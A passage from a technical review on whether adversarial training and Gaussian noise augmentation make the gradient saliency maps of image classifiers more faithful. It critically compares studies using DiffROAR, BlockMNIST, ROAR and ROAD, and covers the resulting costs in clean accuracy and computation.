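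A near-zero loss gradient on the sand means that very small changes to the sand hardly affect the loss. Removing the sand could still have a large effect, because the network's response to it may be saturated. The outline also doesn't show whether the gradient ranks the hump and the legs in the right order.

Part of this scepticism has a good reply. If a robust network's gradient is small in distractor regions, that is a property of the network, and we can test it by changing those regions. Srinivas and colleagues did this with a dataset modelled on BlockMNIST, in which each image has a handwritten digit and a distractor, the letter "A", placed at random above or below it. They added noise to the digit or to the letter and measured the change in the output. A standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially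 trained one.

This test supports the claim that the robust network largely ignores the letter, and it doesn't rely on anyone's impression of a map. However, the letter is the same in every image, which probably makes it easier to ignore than the background of a photograph. The test also treats the digit as a single region, so the gradient could still rank the digit's strokes in the wrong order.

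## Faithfulness tests on noise-trained and adversarially trained models

Shah and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of gradients from standard and robust networks, and found a large advantage for adversarial training. Other studies only partly support this result, and far fewer studies have tested noise augmentation.

### DiffROAR on four datasets

Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on SVHN and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. They also trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. They trained robust versions of each network with eight-step PGD, using both Euclidean and per-pixel limits on the perturbation.

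They then computed DiffROAR, which is positive when new networks trained on the highest-ranked k% of pixels are more accurate than those trained on the lowest-ranked k%. Their baselines were a random ranking and the gradient of a linear model, which ranks the pixels in the same order for every image.

| Dataset and network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, fully connected | Positive for all k below 100% | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
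| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | About the same as a random ranking for most k | Positive for all k below 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the standard gradient ranked pixels considerably worse than chance when fewer than 40% of them were kept. Larger perturbation budgets raised the score on all four datasets. The largest gap Shah and colleagues describe comes from an SVHN network trained with a per-pixel budget of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. At k = 5%, its highest-ranked pixels gave accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than its lowest-ranked ones.

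Whether standard networks score below zero depends somewhat on the architecture. At k = 20%, DenseNet-121 scored about −5 points, but Inception-v3 scored about 2 and VGG-11 about 1. Adversarial training with a per-pixel budget of 6 raised all three to roughly 15, so the gap between standard and robust networks is more consistent than the sign of the standard score. The gap also persisted when the learning rate, weight decay and momentum used in retraining were changed, and it appeared with both the loss gradient and the logit gradient.

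A harder problem is that the mask's shape can reveal the class, especially with robust gradients, which tend to follow the edges of objects. Shah and colleagues argue that the replacement value has no effect because they apply the same operation to every class. They also got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the gaps with Gaussian noise instead of zeros. This addresses the replacement value but not the shape, because the positions of the gaps still depend on the image. One could measure the effect of shape by training a network on the masks alone, with every remaining pixel set to white.

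The results also changed when Shah and colleagues skipped the retraining and tested the original networks on the masked images. Standard ResNets still violated assumption (A) and robust ones still satisfied it, but both standard and robust fully connected networks satisfied it. The researchers attribute this inconsistency to the networks' unfamiliarity with masked images, which is plausible, especially when few pixels remain. However, the test without retraining evaluates the gradient on the network that produced it. A standard fully connected network's gradient might rank the pixels sensibly for that network without identifying the pixels most useful to a new one.

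Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR assumes the retrained networks learn the same features as the original, and they cite evidence that networks with the same architecture learn similar features across training runs. This evidence is less reassuring for robust networks, which may use different features.

### BlockMNIST

To avoid this assumption, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the information about the label was. Each image consists of two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, called the null block, contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

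Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting the whole null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, so by this test neither kind of network relies on that block. But the gradients of the standard ResNet-18 and the standard fully connected network highlighted both the digit and the null block, while those of the adversarially trained versions highlighted only the digit. Counting how many of the highest-ranked pixels fell in the null block confirmed this visual difference. The results were similar for digits 2 and 4, for digits 3 and 7, and with ten classes.

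Shah and colleagues suspected that standard networks' gradients highlight the null block because other images in the dataset have their digit there, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they made BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the top block. Standard networks trained on it had gradients that highlighted the digit and not the null block. This is good evidence for feature leakage, since the null block still contained its pattern of lines and the main change was where a digit could appear.

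The networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top learned to respond to digits in one place, although a convolutional network might be expected to treat a digit the same way wherever it appears. When the digit was in the bottom block, their accuracy was only about 55%, hardly better than guessing.

The noise in a trained network's gradients doesn't seem to be left over from its random initial weights. On the four benchmark datasets, gradient values before and after standard training were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times larger.

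### Whether the gradient on the null block is wrong

A serious objection to calling feature leakage a failure is that a large gradient in the null block may correctly measure the network's sensitivity to that block. If a digit could have appeared there, drawing one might well change the network's output.

Shah and colleagues accept that the gradient reflects such hypothetical changes and that this seems natural in hindsight, but they reply that people use attributions to find which parts of the actual image mattered. Someone who sees the null block highlighted will probably conclude, wrongly, that its pattern of lines was important.

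A smaller example that they constructed makes the disagreement easier to see. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The last five coordinates never carry information. Up to a constant factor, the classifier that they derive for standard training is

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅,

as long as this sum is between −1 and 1. Suppose the signal is x₃ = 1. The gradient is then 1 for each of the first five coordinates and 0 for the rest.

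If reliance means the effect of setting a coordinate to zero, only x₃ matters. Setting it to zero takes f from 1 to 0, while setting x₁ to zero does nothing because it is zero already. But lowering x₁ by 0.5 lowers f by 0.5, exactly as lowering x₃ by 0.5 does. The gradient is therefore right about sensitivity and wrong as a guide to what decided this example. (Multiplying the gradient by the input would single out x₃.)

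The general theorem replaces each coordinate with a block of values and adds a little noise. For one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of infinite width, Shah and colleagues prove that there is a maximum-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the same nonzero length in every block that can hold the signal and is zero in the blocks that never do. A maximum-margin classifier is one whose lowest score for the correct label is as high as possible, given a limit on the weights. Earlier work showed that if gradient descent converges in such a network, it converges to a maximum-margin classifier, but the theorem doesn't show that training finds this particular one. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, though, a network with 10,000 hidden units also gave equal weight to all five coordinates that could hold the signal.

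The standard networks trained on BlockMNIST provide some evidence that the highlighting in the null block reflects real sensitivity. Shah and colleagues tested five other attribution methods, and all of them highlighted both blocks. One was occlusion, which covers a small patch of the image and records the change in the network's output, so covering parts of the null block must have changed the output. Setting the whole null block to zero rarely changed the predicted class, but a very confident network can keep its prediction even when its logits change substantially. The occlusion maps are pictures, so they don't show how large the change was.

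### What adversarial training changed in the example

The classifier f has little resistance to an adversary who may change every coordinate by 0.35. With x₃ = 1, lowering the first five coordinates by 0.35 each takes f from 1 to −0.75, which reverses the prediction. When Shah and colleagues trained a network with this budget, its gradient highlighted only the coordinate that held the signal. They conjecture that adversarial training leads to a classifier of the form

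g(x) = Σ_{i=1}^{5} [ ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1) ],

again up to a constant factor. A coordinate has no effect on g until its absolute value exceeds one third. At x₃ = 1 the gradient is 3 for x₃ and 0 for everything else. After the same attack, x₃ is 0.65 and contributes 0.95, while the other four coordinates subtract 0.05 each. This leaves g at 0.75, so the prediction is still correct.

The conjecture needs some correction because Shah and colleagues state it for budgets close to 0.5, where g fails on ten-coordinate inputs. With a budget of 0.49, the adversary can reduce the contribution of x₃ to 0.53 and make the other four subtract 0.47 each, for a total of −1.35. A classifier that always outputs zero has a better worst case, so g can't be the maximum-margin classifier. The experiment at 0.35 is therefore stronger evidence than the theory.

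In this example, adversarial training made the gradient more useful by making the network insensitive to small changes in coordinates without a signal. Smoothness doesn't explain the improvement, because training also made the function less linear. The gradient of f is constant wherever the sum is between −1 and 1, while the gradient of g jumps each time a coordinate crosses one third.

Adversarial training produced a different classifier rather than correcting an explanation of f. For this classifier, sensitivity to small changes in the input happens to agree with the effect of removal.

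### ROAR and the strength of the attack

Before DiffROAR, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) compared standard and adversarially trained networks in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*. They used ROAR and its counterpart KAR ("keep and retrain"), which removes the lowest-ranked pixels instead of the highest-ranked ones. They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images and trained three networks at each level. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly under ROAR and slowly under KAR. They summarised each accuracy curve by an area and subtracted the area for a random ranking.

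Scores generally rose with the strength of the attack used in training, except on KAR for the plain loss gradient of networks trained with a Euclidean limit. Multiplying the gradient by the image improved the scores. Kim and colleagues expected this because both tests remove pixels, and the product estimates the effect of removal better than the gradient alone. Scores also tended to be higher for networks with lower clean accuracy.

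Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the gradient better reflect the network's internal representation. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because ROAR and KAR measure how useful the pixels are to newly trained networks. The experiment also used a small convolutional network that reached only 73.6% accuracy with standard training, so the results may not carry over to stronger networks.

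Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment*, ran ROAR on a ResNet-18 trained in four ways: standard training, PGD with a Euclidean limit, defensive distillation, and Jacobian regularisation (the loss-gradient penalty that Ross and Doshi-Velez used). PGD gave the best ranking, Jacobian regularisation was slightly behind, and defensive distillation was close to standard training.

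Defensive distillation also shrinks the loss gradient, yet it fails on ROAR. ROAR depends only on the order of the pixels, so a smaller gradient doesn't help unless the order improves too. Jacobian regularisation does well, which suggests that PGD itself isn't essential.

Zeng and colleagues also varied the budget and the number of PGD steps. The table gives the accuracy of new networks after removing the highest-ranked 80% of pixels, where lower accuracy is better. Per-pixel budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale.

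| Limit | Budget | 20-step training | 40-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1.0 | 66.4% | 66.1% |
| Euclidean | 1.5 | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| Euclidean | 2.0 | 65.0% | 64.5% |
| Euclidean | 2.5 | 63.9% | 65.8% |
| Per pixel | 4 | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Per pixel | 8 | 66.3% | 65.2% |
| Per pixel | 16 | 71.7% | 70.9% |

Changing the number of steps moved the result by up to 1.8 points, so most of the differences among the Euclidean budgets are too small to interpret. The per-pixel budget of 16 did clearly worse than the budget of 8, perhaps because 16 is too large for CIFAR-10. Zeng and colleagues found no strong relation between robustness and faithfulness, whereas Kim and colleagues and Shah and colleagues reported a steady rise. The studies used different networks, ranges of budgets and scores, any of which could explain the disagreement.

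Meanwhile, the gradient maps looked more like the photographs as the budget grew, both by eye and by the alignment measure of Etmann and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues remark that, of their four kinds of training, only those that produced understandable maps produced faithful ones. This pattern doesn't extend to the choice of budget, because their table shows that a larger budget could improve the resemblance without improving the ROAR score.

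### Choosing the norm to shape the gradient

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, used the dual norm to work out which limit or penalty on the perturbation encourages the kind of gradient they want. Besides the usual limit on each pixel, they tried limiting the Euclidean length of the change within each patch, which encourages gradients that are zero across whole patches. They also used the elastic net, which penalises both the sum of the entries' absolute values and the sum of their squares.

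They trained EfficientNet-B0 networks on Imagenette with one-step attacks and averaged DiffROAR over nine values of k, from 10% to 90%, and three random initialisations. Each of the two parts of the elastic net penalty has its own strength, and the table shows the setting with the highest DiffROAR.

| Training | Strength | DiffROAR (points) | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 1.81 | 0.47 |
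| Per-pixel limit | 0.01 | 2.95 | 0.57 |
| Per-pixel limit | 0.05 | 2.12 | 0.62 |
| Per-pixel limit | 0.10 | 1.97 | 0.66 |
| Patch limit | 0.10 | 2.57 | 0.50 |
| Patch limit | 0.50 | 1.32 | 0.49 |
| Patch limit | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Elastic net | 0.01 and 0.05 | 3.24 | 0.57 |

Mild adversarial training improved faithfulness, but stronger training with the per-pixel or patch limit erased most of the gain or more than all of it. With the per-pixel limit, the gradient became steadily sparser while its DiffROAR score fell. Among the per-pixel networks, the one with the sparsest gradient therefore had the lowest DiffROAR score, so sparsity would have been a misleading proxy for faithfulness.

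The decline conflicts with the results of Shah and colleagues, where larger budgets always helped. One possible reason is that Gong and colleagues used single-step attacks, which can leave a network with no resistance to PGD when the budget is large. They also retrained a ResNet-34 to test the pixels chosen by an EfficientNet, so the retrained networks may have relied on different features. Four of their nine values of k are above 50%, where the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked sets overlap, which moves the average towards zero. Differences of about a point are hard to judge because the published table doesn't report variation between runs.

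Gong and colleagues also used a synthetic dataset with known informative regions. Each image has a background, an area that shows where the object is, and distinguishing features that determine the class. When they scored the maps on all three regions, adversarial training did not improve recall or precision. With the per-pixel limit, for example, recall fell from 9.9% to 6.4% and precision from 32.6% to 29.2%. The results were much better when they counted the area that locates the object as background:

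| Training | Recall | Precision | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.5% | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Per-pixel limit | 65.1% | 30.8% | 4.7% |
| Elastic net | 65.7% | 31.3% | 4.7% |

This is fairly good evidence that adversarial training shifted the gradient towards the features that distinguish the classes. It is weaker evidence that each gradient is faithful to its network, because the standard network may really have responded to the area around the object. The scoring compares each map with a diagram of the dataset and does not test how the network responds when a region changes.

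Another experiment compared gradient maps with records of where experts looked when identifying birds. The supplement to *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* reports that the top 5% of pixels in a standard network's map had a 33.4% overlap with the top 5% in the gaze map. Adversarial training with a Euclidean penalty left the overlap between 31.8% and 34.2%. Gong and colleagues raised it to 50.6% only by using the gaze maps to weight the perturbations during training. These results show that a robust network's gradient need not match human attention, but the low overlap doesn't mean the gradients are unfaithful, because the networks may have relied on valid features that experts don't look at.

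### ROAD scores and two kinds of stability

Bhusal and colleagues compared three versions of a network on each of three datasets: one with standard training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training plus a filter that blurs the feature maps (the grids of intermediate values) after the network's first block. They used a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for Imagenette. They examined the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

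Their attack settings complicate the comparison. For Imagenette, the budget was 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, but the step size was 2. Each pixel could move by at most 1 in either direction, so every step pushed it to one end of its range, and the 20 steps could not settle on a value in between. This may not matter much if the loss is nearly linear over such a small budget, because the worst change is then at the extremes anyway. But the resulting network is a poor example of a robust one, since its accuracy under attack was only 12.2%, compared with 1.6% for the standard network.

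The stated CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, is more than three times the budget that Mądry and colleagues used. A larger budget should make an attack more damaging, yet accuracy under attack was higher, at 54.3% compared with their 45.8%. The attack used to measure this accuracy may have been weaker than the stated settings suggest.

The gains in sparsity and in steadiness under Gaussian noise also appeared on datasets other than CIFAR-10. For the plain gradient, the Gini index rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on Imagenette, where the network was barely robust. Blurring the feature maps further improved steadiness, which Bhusal and colleagues measured with SSIM, a score for the structural similarity of two images.

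They found that relative output stability got worse. This metric divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits and takes the largest value over small changes to the image. Lower scores are better.

| Dataset | Map | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
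| Imagenette | Gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Imagenette | Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Bhusal and colleagues interpret the increase as a trade-off in which adversarial training makes maps sparser but less stable relative to the output. Much of the increase could come from the way the score is calculated, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Suppose a small change to the image alters a standard network's map by 50% and its logits by 0.2, for a score of 2.5. If the same change alters a robust network's map by 30% and its logits by 0.1, the score is 3. The robust network's map changed less, but it scores as less stable because its logits changed by a proportionally smaller amount.

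Sparsity can also inflate the score, because the formula divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's original value, and a sparse map has many pixels near zero. A pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 counts twenty times as much as one that goes from 1 to 1.1. A useful follow-up would repeat the measurement with the change in the whole map divided by the size of the whole map, and with the logits of each network on a common scale.

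For faithfulness, Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps by interpolation. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Map | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
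| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Imagenette | Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

They say that adversarially trained models typically score higher, which overstates the result for the plain gradient. Its score rose by 0.03 on CIFAR-10, fell by 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST and stayed the same on Imagenette. The score for Integrated Gradients rose by 0.07 on two of the three datasets. Blurring raised the plain gradient's score on Imagenette but lowered the score for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST.

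Even the larger gains are hard to interpret because raw scores of this kind aren't comparable between networks. If removing pixels disturbs the robust network less, its score might stay the same even though its gradient has improved.

### What people thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students, all with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw maps from all three networks for ten Fashion-MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images, in random order and without being told which network produced each map. They rated two statements from 1 to 5: that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification.

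| Rating | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% preferred the one from the network with blurring, 27% the one from ordinary adversarial training and 15% the standard one. They often described the standard maps as too noisy and the adversarial ones as sharper but incomplete.

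The study clearly shows that people prefer these maps. It doesn't test whether the maps helped anyone understand the networks, because the students never had to predict what a network would do or identify which features it used. Yeh and colleagues had asked people which half of an image each network relied on, a question with a known answer. Without such a question, the students' higher trust could be misplaced, since adversarial training raised trust by about a point on a five-point scale, while the ROAD score for the same kind of map fell by 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST and rose by only 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

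### Tests of noise augmentation

The most direct comparison of noise augmentation with adversarial training is in the supplement by Gong and colleagues. They trained Imagenette networks with added Gaussian noise. The gradient maps were less noisy than those of a standard network, but looked much worse than those of a network trained with the elastic net. They conclude that the sparse maps of adversarially trained networks are not just a result of adding noise. However, they compared the maps by eye, without a faithfulness score, and don't give the standard deviation of the noise. The effect of small noise grows with the square of its standard deviation, so a different value could have changed the outcome considerably.

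The quantitative test by McClure and colleagues, on artificial brain images, found no significant improvement, but the noise was very weak.

Some indirect evidence suggests that noise augmentation might improve faithfulness. Zeng and colleagues found that Jacobian regularisation, whose effect resembles that of small noise, improved the ROAR score almost as much as PGD did. But Jacobian regularisation and noise augmentation are not interchangeable. A convincing test would train one architecture with several noise levels and several adversarial budgets, then compare the networks at similar clean accuracy, using a score that doesn't depend on the scale of their logits.

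The studies also cover a narrow range of architectures. All the networks in the table below are fully connected or convolutional, and Bhusal and colleagues name transformers and larger datasets as the next step.

| Study | Training compared with standard | Test | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | PGD, both limits | DiffROAR on four datasets | Large gain, rising with budget | New networks may use other features, and mask shape may reveal the class |
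| Shah and colleagues | PGD, Euclidean limit | BlockMNIST | Gradient avoids the null block | Standard gradient may correctly show sensitivity there |
| Kim and colleagues | PGD, both limits | ROAR and KAR on CIFAR-10 | Gain usually rises with budget | Retraining, and a weak base network |
| Zeng and colleagues | PGD, gradient penalty, distillation | ROAR on CIFAR-10 | Gain for PGD and the penalty, none for distillation | Retraining |
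| Gong and colleagues | One-step attacks with three penalties | DiffROAR on Imagenette | Small gain, lost with stronger per-pixel or patch limits | Retraining with a different architecture |
| Gong and colleagues | One-step attacks with three penalties | Synthetic images with known features | Better match to distinguishing features | Depends on how the regions are grouped, and tests the data more than the network |
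| Bhusal and colleagues | PGD, per-pixel limit | ROAD on three datasets | Almost no gain for plain gradients, gain on two datasets for Integrated Gradients | Raw scores compared across networks, and doubtful attack settings |
| Gong and colleagues, supplement | Gaussian noise | Visual comparison on Imagenette | Cleaner than standard, worse than adversarial | No faithfulness score or stated noise level |
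| McClure and colleagues | Weak random noise | Artificial brain images with known features | No significant gain | Very little noise added |

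## The cost in accuracy on clean data

Noise augmentation and adversarial training both tend to lower accuracy on ordinary test images. The drop ranges from less than half a percentage point to more than 20 percentage points, depending on the method, its strength, the architecture and the dataset.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues use an artificial task to explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean data. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

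With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 2/√d = 0.02, a classifier that uses only one weak feature is right 50.8% of the time. Averaging all of them leaves the mean at 0.02y but reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. The mean is then two standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign 97.7% of the time and is more accurate than the strong feature.

Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.04, twice the lean. Shifting each weak feature by that much against the label changes the mean of their average from 0.02y to −0.02y, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. The strong feature keeps its sign, because its magnitude falls only from 1 to 0.96 at worst. A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

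No classifier can avoid this conflict. Suppose the strong feature is 1 and the weak features average −0.02. On clean data, nearly all such examples have the label −1 and a misleading strong feature, so an accurate classifier must predict −1. But an attacked example with the label 1 can look the same. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has an accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack (19 is 0.95/0.05). A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with complete knowledge of the distribution.

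### The gradients in the artificial task

The best linear classifier for clean data uses every feature. It gives the strong feature a weight of 2.94 and each weak feature a weight of 2η, or 0.04. An adversary with budget ε reduces the lean from η to η − ε, so the best weight for a weak feature falls to 2(η − ε) and reaches zero when ε equals η. (This ignores the slight shift in x₁.)

| Budget in training | Weight of strong feature | Weight of each weak feature | Clean accuracy |
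|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 0.04 | 99.2% |
| 0.01 | 2.94 | 0.02 | 98.5% |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 2.94 | 0 | 95% |

Because the models are linear, these weights are their gradients, and each gradient describes its own model exactly, at every input and for changes of any size. The last gradient is far sparser and easier to read than the first because robust training changed the model, but it isn't more faithful.

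People can still misread the first gradient if they look only at the top of the ranking, because they will miss most of the evidence. The strong feature has over 70 times the weight of any weak one, but it raises or lowers the score for the correct label by only 2.94, while the weak features together raise it by an average of 8. This mistake is impossible with the robust model, since the weak features have no influence, but that model is 4.2 points less accurate.

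Random noise of the same size (σ = 0.04) raises the standard deviation of each weak feature in this task from 1 to only 1.0008, and the weak features together still give 97.7% accuracy. Noise augmentation at this level would therefore leave both clean accuracy and the gradient practically unchanged.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. They also got a robust classifier from standard training by restricting it to the well-correlated pixels. Adding less correlated pixels then raised the classifier's clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

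### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

The trade-off is built into the artificial task, but it may not exist for photographs. If images of different classes always differ by more than twice the budget, a classifier can label every image within the budget of a cat "cat" and every image within the budget of a dog "dog" without conflict, which would make it both accurate and robust. People seem to come close to being both. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, and that a trained network may rely on fragile features even if a perfect classifier exists.

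If the task allows both accuracy and robustness, the loss of clean accuracy must come from too little data or from the training method. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, because it worked as data augmentation. With more images, the gain shrank and then became a loss. This suggests that a little more data would not remove the loss, but vastly more might, since a robust classifier may need many more examples than a standard one.

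There is better evidence that the loss of clean accuracy depends on the training method. *Robust Alignment* (2026) presents a modified form of adversarial training that achieved higher accuracy than ordinary PGD training, both on clean data and under attack, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Some of the usual loss is therefore avoidable, although beating PGD training is easier than matching the clean accuracy of a standard network. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* attributes the tradeoff to how researchers define robustness.

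The loss of clean accuracy has also shrunk over time. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared standard models with the 186 robust ones on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 25 points lower in clean accuracy than the best standard model of the time, while those published in 2024 averaged about 14 points lower. Better architectures probably explain part of this, but the gap would not have shrunk so much if the images alone determined the trade-off.

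Some of the conflict may still be unavoidable at large budgets. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with a per-pixel budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. They estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the altered images. Their projections of robustness as model size and data grow also level off near 90%. The human study was small, and it concerns the highest possible accuracy under attack, not how much clean accuracy a network must give up. But it suggests that a budget of 8 sometimes turns one class into another at this resolution, in which case robustness to every such change is the wrong goal.

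### The price of training with noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained Inception v3 networks on ImageNet with Gaussian noise. They drew the noise's standard deviation, σ, at random between zero and an upper bound, so σ was typically about half the bound.

| Upper bound on σ | Clean training images | Clean test images | Noisy test images |
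|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.5% | 75.9% | – |
| 0.1 | 90.8% | 75.5% | 73.9% |
| 0.2 | 89.9% | 75.2% | 70.9% |
| 0.4 | 87.7% | 74.2% | 65.2% |
| 0.6 | 86.1% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| 0.8 | 84.6% | 72.4% | 54.0% |

Even the strongest noise lowered accuracy on clean test images by only 3.5 points. Accuracy on the training images fell by 6.9 points, so the noise also reduced overfitting, which offset part of the loss in test accuracy.

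The loss of accuracy seems to be larger on CIFAR-10. Light artificial fog hardly affects a standard network there (94.9% accuracy, compared with 95% on clean images), so accuracy in light fog roughly indicates clean accuracy. It was 91.5% for a network trained with σ up to 0.1, 78.9% for one trained with σ up to 0.4, and 86.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. These figures may slightly understate the clean accuracy of the robust networks, which perform poorly in fog. The loss is possibly smaller on ImageNet because its photographs have many more pixels, so a network can average away more of the noise.

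Both kinds of training can also reduce accuracy on some corrupted images, which clean accuracy doesn't measure. When Ford and colleagues severely reduced the contrast of CIFAR-10 images, the standard network classified 85.7% of them correctly, compared with 55.3% for the adversarially trained network and 19.4% for the network trained with noise of σ up to 0.1. Low contrast makes the differences between images smaller, perhaps small enough that the networks trained with noise or adversarial examples have learned to ignore them. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, though, both of these networks were about 81% accurate, compared with 76.3% for the standard network.

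Comparable figures for newer architectures are hard to find. Noise doesn't always reduce accuracy on clean data. Wiemann and colleagues claim in their title that impulse noise improved performance on clean images.

### The price of adversarial training

Bunzel gives the clean accuracy of the most robust model in each of RobustBench's four categories. Bunzel also gives the average loss in clean accuracy for all robust models that have a standard counterpart with an identical architecture. Per-pixel budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale.

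| Dataset and budget | Most robust model | Its clean accuracy | Its accuracy under AutoAttack | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 per pixel | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 per pixel | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4 per pixel | Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

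When Bunzel made the comparison in 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, so these may not be the best results today. All four leading models also use MeanSparse, a technique applied after training to make a network more robust, so their results aren't due to adversarial training alone.

On CIFAR-10, such results depend on very large networks and often on extra data. The WideResNet-94-16 has more than 316 million weights, judging by the size Bartoldson and colleagues give for a shallower network of the same width. Their best network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack after training on 300 million synthetic images. On ImageNet, however, 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra data.

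Some of the average losses are probably underestimates. Bunzel took the standard models' accuracies from published papers and model collections, and for ImageNet chose the original training recipes over later, improved ones. Some robust models were also trained on extra data that their standard counterparts lacked. Only two robust models beat their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Retraining both versions with the same recipe and data could erase a lead that small.

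Architecture also makes a large difference, so the accuracy lost on one architecture is a poor guide to the loss on another. *EasyRobust* (2025) reports tests on ImageNet with a budget of 4. An adversarially trained VGG13, an early convolutional network, had 49.1% clean accuracy and 23.1% under AutoAttack. A small vision transformer scored 1.3 points higher than a ResNet-50 of similar size on clean images and 4.3 points higher under attack.

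### Computing cost

Noise augmentation adds almost no time to a training step, but Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that adversarial training with a ten-step attack requires nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. Training their best CIFAR-10 network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, which is a lot for images of 32 by 32 pixels, though most of this was due to the size of the network and its dataset.

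Adversarial training takes less compute with fewer attack steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four ImageNet classifiers that other researchers trained with only three steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of 4. Even one step can be enough if the budget is small. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a single-step method, N-FGSM, with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-100. With a budget of 8, accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.7% for N-FGSM and 23.8% for PGD. With a budget of 32, it fell to zero and 4.1%, respectively. People who want better gradients and don't need much robustness can probably use small budgets, where single-step training works nearly as well as PGD.

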